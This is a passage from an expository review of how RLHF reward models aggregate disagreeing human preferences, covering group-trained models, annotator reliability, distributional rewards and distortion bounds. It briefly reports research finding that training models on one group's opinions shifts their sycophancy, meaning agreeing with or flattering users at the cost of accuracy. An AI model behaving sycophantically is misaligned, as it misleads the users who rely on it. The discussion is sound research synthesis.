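A and B are almost level in the personal rankings, but the world rankings clearly favour A. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to this pair alone, ignoring ties, would put A ahead by 0.15 on the personal rankings and by 0.98 on the world rankings. One participant who moved A from third place to first explained that "with the modern world", the best answer takes no side but gives arguments.

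One prompt and 14 people are too few to establish how often the two rankings differ or in which direction. But the result shows that the same people's answers can produce two different rewards, depending on which question a developer asks. Developers collect most preference datasets by asking annotators only which response is better, leaving them to decide for whom.

Participants could also mark a response as unacceptable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, analysed 319 prompts on which at least one person had done so. On 175 of them, nobody rejected at least one of the four responses, while on the other 144 every response was unacceptable to someone. They also found 50 prompts on which at least half the participants accepted a response that more than a quarter both rejected and ranked below the other three. A pooled reward would reflect only that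 the response lost some comparisons.

### What participants said they wanted

Rankings leave out people's reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same panel's criteria to recover some of those reasons. For each prompt, participants had rated six supplied criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

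The criteria often conflict. For example, one user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants on balance wanted the answer to keep to the economic advantages and leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but they also wanted it to include the Islamic context and assess the effect on gender equality. Two responses could each lose votes for doing what other participants had asked for.

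To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it meets, with each criterion counting for

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4),

and divide by the highest total achievable. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only slightly. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10, because nobody else saw it. So one person's strong view can count as much as the milder view of 16. And if half the raters give a criterion +10 and the other half −10, the average is zero and the criterion drops out of the score, although everyone cared about it.

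A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the panel. In one example, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list requires a neutral tone with no personal opinion, but it also requires the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would not call that affirmation neutral. Anyone can read the requirement in the list and object to it, which is an advantage over a reward that encodes the same view implicitly.

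To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 returning and 297 new. Participants ranked three responses to each of 140 prompts: the panel's original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. Both returning and new participants preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual choices. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, the full criteria matched 75% of the pairwise orderings and the short list matched 76%.

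The two results are compatible because some participants disagree with the average order. Suppose 72% of participants side with the average order on a typical pair. A score that gets the order right 75% of the time would then predict 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 28% = 61% of individual choices. Even a score that always got the order right would predict only 72%. For a developer, the 75% figure is relevant to predicting the panel's overall ranking, and the 60% figure to predicting what a given user would prefer.

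The scores matched the average order less often on the original four responses, 61% of the time with the full criteria and 58% with the short list. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses differ too much to compare directly. Even so, the lower figures are a reason not to assume that stated criteria explain most of what drives people's rankings.

### Training on one group's judgements

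A difference between groups' answers matters for a reward only if it persists through training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Everyone judged responses to gender-related prompts from the same pool, so differences in topic could not explain differences between groups, as they might in PRISM. Participants rated single responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, rather than comparing responses.

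Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People in their fifties rated them about 41% less helpful than the youngest group did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they presumably describe the odds of a higher rating, not a distance along the scale.

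People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Knowing someone's group therefore doesn't help a developer much in predicting how that person will rate a particular response.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven language models. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size.

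GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models by its own standard, so the scores don't establish that some groups' ratings produce better models. Conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original responses than other participants had. A model that learned their standard could well look less emotionally aware to a judge that doesn't share it. The experiment shows that the choice of group measurably changes a model's behaviour. It does not show which model each group would prefer, because the researchers did not have the groups judge the results.

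How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. These are the reductions in toxicity compared with an untrained model:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater per response | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

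Averaging does almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one label per response and so about a third as many training examples. The extra examples might explain part of the advantage of keeping every rating, but a likelier explanation is that it, like averaging, preserves some of the minority's view, which a majority vote deletes. Ratings of the same response varied in about 85% of cases, so the method that required full agreement had very little data to learn from.

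Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained models to reflect 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They used opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center rather than asking members of these groups to compare responses. A language model turned each survey question into a conversational query and wrote replies that argued for each answer. The reply that matched a group's most common answer became the chosen response, and a reply for another answer became the rejected one.

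The researchers trained only on questions where the groups' most common answers differed. Democrats and Republicans differed on 939 of the 1,065 available questions, and men and women on 450. These counts can exaggerate how much the groups disagree, because a shift of a few percentage points can change which answer is most common.

On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, Zhao and colleagues checked how often each model favoured its own group's answer and how often it favoured another group's:

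| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Naming the group in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Imitating the chosen replies | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Training a model on a group's opinions clearly moves its answers towards that group's, while naming the group in the prompt does little. Even the best method gives the group's most common answer less than half the time. The same amount of data helped some groups more than others. The untrained models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap. They also matched men slightly better than women, but training improved the match with women about three times as much, so the trained models matched women better.

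The training also had side effects. Zhao and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy, on prompts that gave no hint of anyone's group. Sycophancy changed differently for different groups, and some measures rose while others fell, so averaging all the measures hid most of the change.

This design makes each group look more united than it is. Even if only 45% of a group gave the most common answer, every training pair treats that answer as the group's view. The experiment is good evidence that models can absorb systematic differences between sets of opinions, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer collected comparisons from the same groups, since those comparisons would include the disagreement within each group.

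### Whose opinions reward models favour

Researchers can also start from a finished reward model and ask whose opinions it resembles. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven public reward models on survey questions that 60 American demographic groups had answered. The method scores every possible answer to a question and converts the scores into shares that add up to one, with each share proportional to e^r for an answer with score r. It then measures how closely these shares align with a group's actual answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

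The choice of reward model affected the level of alignment far more than the choice of group did. In a parallel test on PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the seven models. The ordering of the groups was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models aligned most closely with people from the American South with less formal education. Their rankings correlated strongly for income groups (0.91) but much less for education groups (0.42), so the finding about education is less secure. Prompting the models to favour a particular group did not remove the differences.

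These levels of alignment are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the rewards. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a question with two answers, a reward model with a score gap of 0.4 predicts almost exactly that split, for an alignment of about 1. Multiplying all its scores by five changes the prediction to 88 to 12 and lowers the alignment to 0.72, although the model's order of preference stays the same.

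The ranking of groups has a similar weakness. A reward model that scores both answers equally has an alignment of 0.9 with a group split 60 to 40, but only 0.6 with a group split 90 to 10. Reward models with small score gaps will therefore seem more aligned with evenly divided groups. This might explain why groups with more extreme political views tended to rank poorly in the audit.

The way researchers phrase the task also affects audit results. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and related systems on social and ethical questions. On one set of everyday moral judgements, a leading reward model chose the acceptable action 39% of the time under one prompt format and 99.6% under another. An auditor who used only the first format would have reported that the model usually favours the unacceptable action.

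With that caution, their results on stereotypes suggest that a single bias score can mislead. Given two sentences, one that fit a stereotype and one that contradicted it, leading reward models tended to favour the contradicting sentence for race and religion, and the fitting one for gender and profession. These tendencies nearly cancel when averaged. Reward models with higher scores on a standard benchmark avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes.

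Neither kind of audit shows where a reward model's preferences came from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that they can come in large part from the language model a developer starts with, rather than from the annotators. They had ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a reward model on each family with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

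Across the ten models, Gemma-based reward models ranked words about relationships higher, while Llama-based ones ranked words about individual achievement higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and persisted as they added preference data.

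One-word answers are an unusual test, and the gap may be smaller for full responses, where annotators' comparisons give the reward model more information. But comparisons cover a tiny part of what a reward model has to score, and for everything else it relies on what its starting model learned. Two developers using different starting models could ask the same people the same questions, fit the same formula, and still get rewards that favour different values.

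## Telling disagreement from error

Suppose 100 people each compare the same two responses, A and B, and 50 choose each. The Bradley–Terry fit gives A and B equal scores. A split like this can come about in at least four ways:

- Indifference: people read both responses and find them about equally good, so a passing mood or a turn of phrase tips each choice.
- Carelessness: people click without reading properly, though they might have had a clear preference if they had read.
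- An ambiguous prompt: people understand the request differently, and each response suits one of the readings.
- Two firm camps: people understand the request the same way, half prefer A and half prefer B, and each person would choose the same way again.

A developer's response to a split between raters should depend on its cause. If raters are indifferent, either response will do. If they were careless, the developer needs better data, and if the prompt was ambiguous, the model should ask what the user meant. The question of whose view should prevail arises only when raters firmly disagree. Taking a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the reward, which leads to the Copeland rule, hides the split whatever its cause.

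### What one anonymous comparison leaves out

Let q be the chance that a particular person chooses response A over response B. Indifferent people and random clickers have a q of 0.5. If people are instead evenly split between firm preferences for A and B, half have a q near 1 and half have a q near 0. The average q is 0.5 in all these cases. If a developer draws people at random and asks each of them once, each answer therefore has a 0.5 chance of being A, and any particular sequence of 100 answers has the same probability, 0.5^100. Asking more people once each would measure the average more precisely, but it wouldn't show how q varies between people.

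A second answer from the same person does reveal something. When the average q is 0.5,

P(same answer twice) = average of q² + (1 − q)² = ½ + 2 × variance of q.

If everyone is indifferent between two responses, people asked to compare them twice give the same answer 50% of the time. If half the people choose A 95% of the time and the other half choose it 5% of the time, they give the same answer 90.5% of the time. Asking twenty people twice would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, as long as they don't just repeat their first answer from memory.

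Repeats alone don't identify all four causes, so a developer needs other checks too:

| Cause of an even split | Same person asked again | Same person on clear-cut pairs | Everyone, after the prompt is clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Same answer about half the time | Picks the better response | Still split |
| Random clicking | Same answer about half the time | Picks either | Still split |
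| Ambiguous prompt, with each person keeping to one reading | Nearly always the same answer | Picks the better response | One response wins |
| Two firm camps | Nearly always the same answer | Picks the better response | Still split |

The check on clear-cut pairs requires several judgements from each annotator and a record of who made them. A developer can also use that record to look for camps, without repeating any question, by checking whether the same people agree with each other across many pairs. Swapping the order of the responses catches annotators who carelessly pick the one on the left every time, which repeating the question in the same order would not. Written reasons help most with ambiguous prompts, since people often mention how they interpreted the question. They are weaker evidence about carelessness, because anyone can make up a reason afterwards.

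### What repeated questions have found

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were often inconsistent on pairs where they had originally called one response only slightly better, so the researchers tested reward models on the "much better" judgements alone. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close calls, where people are most likely to have mild preferences that a developer would still want to know about.

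Survey researchers faced this problem long before RLHF. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times, as if they had no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should look for these "non-attitudes" before deciding how to combine answers. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. But if the choice depends on the wording of the instructions or on which response came first, the reward model may learn those features instead of a preference.

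Annotators can be consistent and still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each could repeat their own judgements on every retest. Their split would look like a lasting disagreement, but the developer could resolve much of it by writing clearer instructions.

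In the same paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So the inconsistent answers did not cancel out, as purely random errors would tend to. But the remaining answers are not necessarily better. If people working in a second language are less consistent, for example, removing inconsistent annotators also removes some of those people's views.

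### What annotators disagree about

Another approach is to read the pairs on which people disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for two datasets that kept each annotator's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

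They then sorted samples of these pairs by the apparent source of disagreement. A pair could have more than one source, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
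| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports only a weaker claim, that the responses in most split pairs differ in ways people could reasonably disagree about. The researchers inferred the sources of disagreement from the text of each pair, and three of them who labelled the same examples agreed only moderately (0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even when two responses differ in length, the annotators may have disagreed because one of them was skimming. The study can't rule this out because it didn't repeat questions.

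Length and format are the most common sources of these disagreements in both datasets, and most of the disagreements are not ethical. A developer could settle many of those about length and format by letting users choose a style. Refusals and safety account for much more of the disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset that crowdworkers wrote to elicit harmful answers. How often a panel disagrees over values therefore depends heavily on which prompts the developer chooses.

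### Giving each annotator a reliability score

When a dataset records who made each comparison, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is while fitting the reward. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes the usual model, which gives annotator j a number η(j):

P(annotator j chooses A over B) = σ(η(j) × (r(A) − r(B))).

An annotator with a large η nearly always chooses the higher-scoring response, and one with an η of zero chooses at random. The fit gets more information from annotators with a higher η. When two responses have similar scores, the information in one judgement grows with η², so a judgement from an annotator with twice the η is about as informative as four from another annotator.

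Reliability scores help when the problem is carelessness. Suppose two-thirds of a panel choose A over B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, and the other third click at random. The pooled win probability is 75%, so an ordinary fit puts A only 1.1 points ahead. A model with reliability scores can use other pairs to identify the random clickers, disregard their choices, and recover the gap of 2.

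Here η measures how closely a person follows a reward that everyone is supposed to share, whereas choice sharpness describes how reliably they follow their own utility. A person who disagrees with the shared reward therefore gets a low η however carefully they choose.

Suppose 80% of a panel have one set of utilities and 20% have exactly the opposite, on every prompt. On a typical pair, the majority's utility for A is 2 points higher than for B. An ordinary fit to that pair puts A ahead by 0.99. If the reliability model allows negative values of η, it fits the data perfectly by giving the majority a score of 1 and the minority a score of −1, so each minority vote for B counts as evidence for A. If it doesn't, the minority's best-fitting score is zero and their votes have no effect. In both cases, A's lead grows to 2, the gap the developer would have found by asking only the majority.

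If people split into two equal camps and reliability scores can be negative, the result is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine which camp is reliable. Which camp the model treats as reliable depends on the developer's assumptions or the optimisation's starting values.

Asking annotators the same question twice would expose the mistake. Members of the minority would repeat their answer about 79% of the time on such a pair, whereas the model, which gives the pair a score of zero, predicts 50%. A developer should be suspicious of any annotator who agrees with themselves much more often than with the fitted reward.

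Liu, Shi and Sun note that a single score per person is also too coarse, because someone can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. An annotator who shares the majority's standards on factual questions but not on satire would get a middling score, and the fit would give too little weight to their factual judgements as well. Some newer models let reliability vary with the type of prompt. The survey leaves open whether such a model should estimate an average utility, one for each group, or one for each person.

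### Confidence in the score and consensus among people

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict an annotator's reliability with a weighted sum of traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. They estimate the weights together with the reward, alternating between improving one and improving the other. One weight has to stay fixed, because otherwise doubling every reliability score and halving every reward would fit the data equally well.

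They applied it to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Relative to baseline groups, people aged 55 to 64 scored 0.28 higher on what the paper calls rationality, and people in the United States scored 0.16 higher. People in the "other" category for religion scored 0.04 lower. The confidence intervals for these differences all exclude zero.

These numbers measure how well each group's choices fit one shared reward, so "rationality" is too strong a word for them. Groups that supply more of the data have more influence on that reward. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so a group could score well because its questions had clearer answers. The model gives less weight to comparisons from people in minority religions, as it would if they judged less carefully, although the data don't show that they do.

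The method also gives a confidence interval for each reward, which allows for the uncertainty in the reliability weights. In one example, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so Liu, Lu and Sun declared a tie. They also tried choosing, from many candidate responses, the one whose interval had the highest lower end instead of the one with the highest estimated reward. Another reward model, used in place of human judges, gave the responses chosen this way a higher average score in 17 of 20 settings, usually by a small margin.

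These intervals measure how precisely the data determine the shared reward, and they shrink as more comparisons come in. With enough data, a developer could be nearly certain that two responses have equal pooled rewards even if every panel member strongly prefers one or the other.

### Differences that people don't notice

An even split can also occur when people miss a difference they would all agree on. Suppose A and B are medical answers that read equally well, but B gives a dangerous dose in its fourth paragraph. Everyone would prefer A if they noticed the dose, but the vote is even if nobody does. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) calls such a pair "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close".

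Xing's model separates three influences on a choice:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (R(A) − R(B)).

R is the deliberative reward, the value that people would assign after taking in everything relevant. Attention measures how much of the difference in R gets through to the choice. The default covers habits unrelated to R, such as favouring longer answers or whichever response comes first. Quite different combinations produce the same even split:

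| R(A) − R(B) | Attention | Default | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 50% |

Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the three. For any rewards and any levels of attention, the model reproduces every win probability exactly if each pair's default is set to the observed log-odds minus attention times the reward gap. More comparisons of the same kind or a larger reward model therefore don't help. Even if a developer could rule out defaults, the win probabilities would show only which response is better in each pair, not by how much.

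Asking people the same question again doesn't help much here either. A person who overlooks the dose today will probably overlook it next week, and someone who habitually chooses the longer answer will look like part of a group with settled views.

Uneven attention can also change which response comes first. In Xing's example, everyone would rank A above B above C on reflection, but the flaw in C is obvious next to B and harder to see next to A. Suppose A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. A's average win probability is then 0.60 and B's is 0.64, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. The Condorcet winner, A, comes second, as it did with the satirical speeches, but here everyone on the panel would agree on reflection.

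When two responses are close in quality, halving annotators' attention also roughly quadruples the number of judgements a developer needs to find out which is better. Beyond some point, it makes more sense to pay annotators to spend longer on each pair, or to give them tools for checking facts, than to collect more judgements.

Response times may supply some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true gap between the bars' distances from the target each time. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of this gap, but response times revealed more. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. But tilted bars are much simpler than paragraphs, and an annotator who chooses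 quickly between two long texts may have found the choice easy or may not have read them.

Xing also looked for traces of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. Cycles, which no set of scores can fit, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant but small. Xing acknowledges that combining votes from different people and prompts can also produce cycles, so the excess doesn't prove that uneven attention caused them.

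### Scores with a spread

Most public datasets lack repeated questions and response times, so researchers have tried to detect divided opinion from ordinary comparisons. Standard reward models do this badly. A reward model should at least give two responses similar scores when annotators are split between them. Zhang and colleagues found that the score gaps on split pairs were about as large as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when they trained on every individual judgement instead of the majority's choice.

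They measured this by picking a split pair and an agreed pair at random and checking how often the split pair had the smaller gap. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model succeeded 46% of the time when trained on majority choices and 44% when trained on all judgements. Language models acting as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one declared a winner on 74% of split pairs and 73% of agreed pairs.

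Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed a remedy in 2023, in the paper that applied the Borda result to RLHF. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread s for each response and treats the scores as following a bell curve. When an annotator chooses A over B, the loss is

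−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. This is the chance that a random score for A exceeds a random score for B. The other version, called categorical, replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two separate camps.

Comparing one pair of responses can't reveal a spread, because a small difference in averages and a large spread both bring the win probability close to 50%. Comparing a response with several rivals can, because a response with a large spread loses more often to weaker rivals and wins more often against stronger ones. Suppose a response has an average of 0, and two rivals have averages of −1 and 1 and spreads of 0.5. If the response also has a spread of 0.5, it beats the weaker rival 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time.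 If its spread is 3, it beats them 63% and 37% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the spread to diagnose hidden context, which for them includes who the annotator was, what instructions they had, and ordinary inconsistency. Unlike a confidence interval, the spread doesn't vanish with unlimited data. They summarise it with the explained variance,

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ + average of s²),

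which is close to 1 when the responses themselves account for nearly all the variation in scores.

To test the diagnosis, they used Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained models on each part and on the two combined, with no record of which instruction applied. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the combined data. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively.

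The method did detect that something was missing, but the absolute numbers are hard to use because an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed instructions in one version and harmlessness data alone in the other. A developer with a single dataset of unknown origin would have nothing to compare its r² with. A low value also doesn't show whether the annotators were split into two camps, followed two sets of instructions or were careless.

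The researchers then used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They gave the reward models pairs of one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often the harmful one scored higher. The cautious versions score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, the value that only 1% of its scores fall below.

| Reward model | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
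|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both, by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model reduced the preference for harmful responses to 13%, from 25% with the standard model, but was 2 points less accurate on helpfulness. All of the improvement came from the caution, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it used average scores. The bell-curve version improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%.

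Suppose a harmful response has an average score of 2 and a spread of 2, because it is helpful but dangerous, while a refusal has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5. The harmful response has the higher average, but its 1st percentile is about −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal, so a cautious rule that compares low percentiles would choose the refusal.

Caution suits this dataset because a response rated very differently under the two sets of instructions is often dangerous. Caution is harder to defend when people disagree over taste or politics. In the satirical speech example, most people ranked the biting speech first but 40% ranked it last, so its scores would be widely spread. A cautious rule that scores by a low percentile would mark it down, in effect giving a veto to the people who like it least.

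Later work still learns a spread of scores, but in a different way. When Zhang and colleagues tested the 2023 bell-curve loss on MultiPref, the resulting model picked the annotators' preferred response only 53% of the time, against about 65% for standard models. Their version also uses ties and whether annotators called a response slightly or significantly better, and it allows the scores of similar responses to be correlated. It matched the standard models' accuracy and told split pairs from agreed ones 62% of the time, up from 55% with the 2023 loss. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the whole distribution of annotators' ratings told them apart 65% of the time. That is not accurate enough to settle whether opinion on a particular pair is divided, but a developer could use it to choose which pairs to show the same people again.

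## What comparisons cannot say about strength of preference

Comparisons record which response people choose, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose AI model advises high school students on applying to college, and which asks its customers which responses they find more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly rather read about something else, while a low-income minority needs the information to see how they could afford college. Because the comparisons don't record this difference in need, the pooled reward favours responses that leave the grant out.

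Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when a response mentions the grant, while the other 20% have low incomes and gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If each customer's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with η = 1, high-income customers pick the response without the grant 73% of the time, and low-income customers nearly always pick the one with it. The response with the grant therefore wins 41.5% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.34 lower than the alternative's. At β = 5, a policy that initially mentions the grant half the time ends up mentioning it only 15% of the time.

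The low-income students lose because they can't choose a response more than 100% of the time. If they gained 5 instead of 10, they would already choose the response with the mention 99.3% of the time, so doubling their gain hardly changes the data.

An average of utilities would favour mentioning the grant here, but it would favour leaving it out if low-income students gained less than 4. The makeup of the company's panel is also part of the problem, since mentioning the grant would win the vote if low-income students made up more than 32% of the panel. Reweighting the panel to match the population would therefore solve the problem for some populations. But in a population where 25% have low incomes, the vote would still go against mentioning the grant, even though mentioning it raises average utility by 1.75.

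### Equal votes, unequal stakes

No cleverer way of fitting the same comparisons can fix this in general, because populations with quite different average utilities can produce identical data. In each of these populations, people choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model with η = 1:

| Population | Share choosing A | A's average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
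| 20% favour A by 6, 80% favour B by 0.51 | 50% | 0.79 |
| 20% favour B by 6, 80% favour A by 0.51 | 50% | −0.79 |
| 20% favour A by 60, 80% favour B by 0.51 | 50% | 11.6 |

In the second row, the minority chooses A 99.8% of the time and the majority chooses it 37.6% of the time, so A is chosen 50% of the time overall. The third row swaps A and B, which also gives 50%. A developer with unlimited anonymous comparisons, one from each person, therefore can't tell whether A or B has the higher average utility. The last row shows that the difference in average utility could be almost any size.

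Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even if people always choose the response they like better, any method a developer uses will rank average utilities wrongly for some population. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend this result to any continuous relation between utility gaps and choices, given at least two responses and two kinds of people. Halpern and colleagues point out that a linear relation is the exception. If each extra unit of utility always raised the chance of choosing A by the same amount, the average win probability would reveal the average gap. But a probability must stay between 0 and 1, so this could hold only over a limited range of gaps.

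The pooled reward can rank responses incorrectly even when the majority and the average agree. In the satirical speech example, suppose the 60% who rank the biting speech first value it at 10, the gentle speech at 1 and the refusal at 0. The other 40% value the gentle speech at 2, the refusal at 1 and the biting speech at 0. The averages are 6 for the biting speech, 1.4 for the gentle speech and 0.4 for the refusal, which matches the majority's choice on every pair. The pooled reward still puts the gentle speech first, because it follows the Borda score.

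The ranking does match average utility in a special case. A person's deviation for a response is their utility for it minus the population's average utility for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks responses by average utility if these deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one, under a mild condition on how they vary. The reward may still misstate the sizes of the gaps between responses. The assumption of a shared distribution is plausible when people differ in many small ways that affect all responses alike. It fails for the grant because opinions about the mention vary far more than opinions about an ordinary paragraph on admissions.

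Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda score equals the average, over people, of its percentile among all the candidates on each person's own scale. Someone's favourite is therefore at the top of their list whether they like it a little or need it badly. They don't treat ignoring strength of preference as purely a fault, because a model that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

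### How much average utility can be lost

Even if a developer can't find the best response, it might reliably find a fairly good one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a method can fall short using distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it might achieve only half of that.

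They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with the same sharpness η. (They call it β.) With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a population much like the one in the table above. Take η = 4.6, and suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost evenly. A's average utility is 0.19 and every other response's is 0.08, but the data give no clue which response is A. With many responses to choose from, a method will almost certainly pick one of the others and get less than half the best average.

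The curve σ is steepest when two responses are about equally good and flattens as the gap between them grows, so a small preference moves the vote more per unit of utility than a large one. The bound is the ratio of the slope at zero to the average slope over the full range of utilities.

Without a KL penalty, maximizing the pooled reward selects the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the bound above. The bound is squared because the Borda scores of two responses depend on how each does against the other candidates, so the proof uses the ratio of slopes twice. They also show that for large η the distortion can be at least about η, so its true rate of growth is somewhere between η and η²/4.

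| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for the pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

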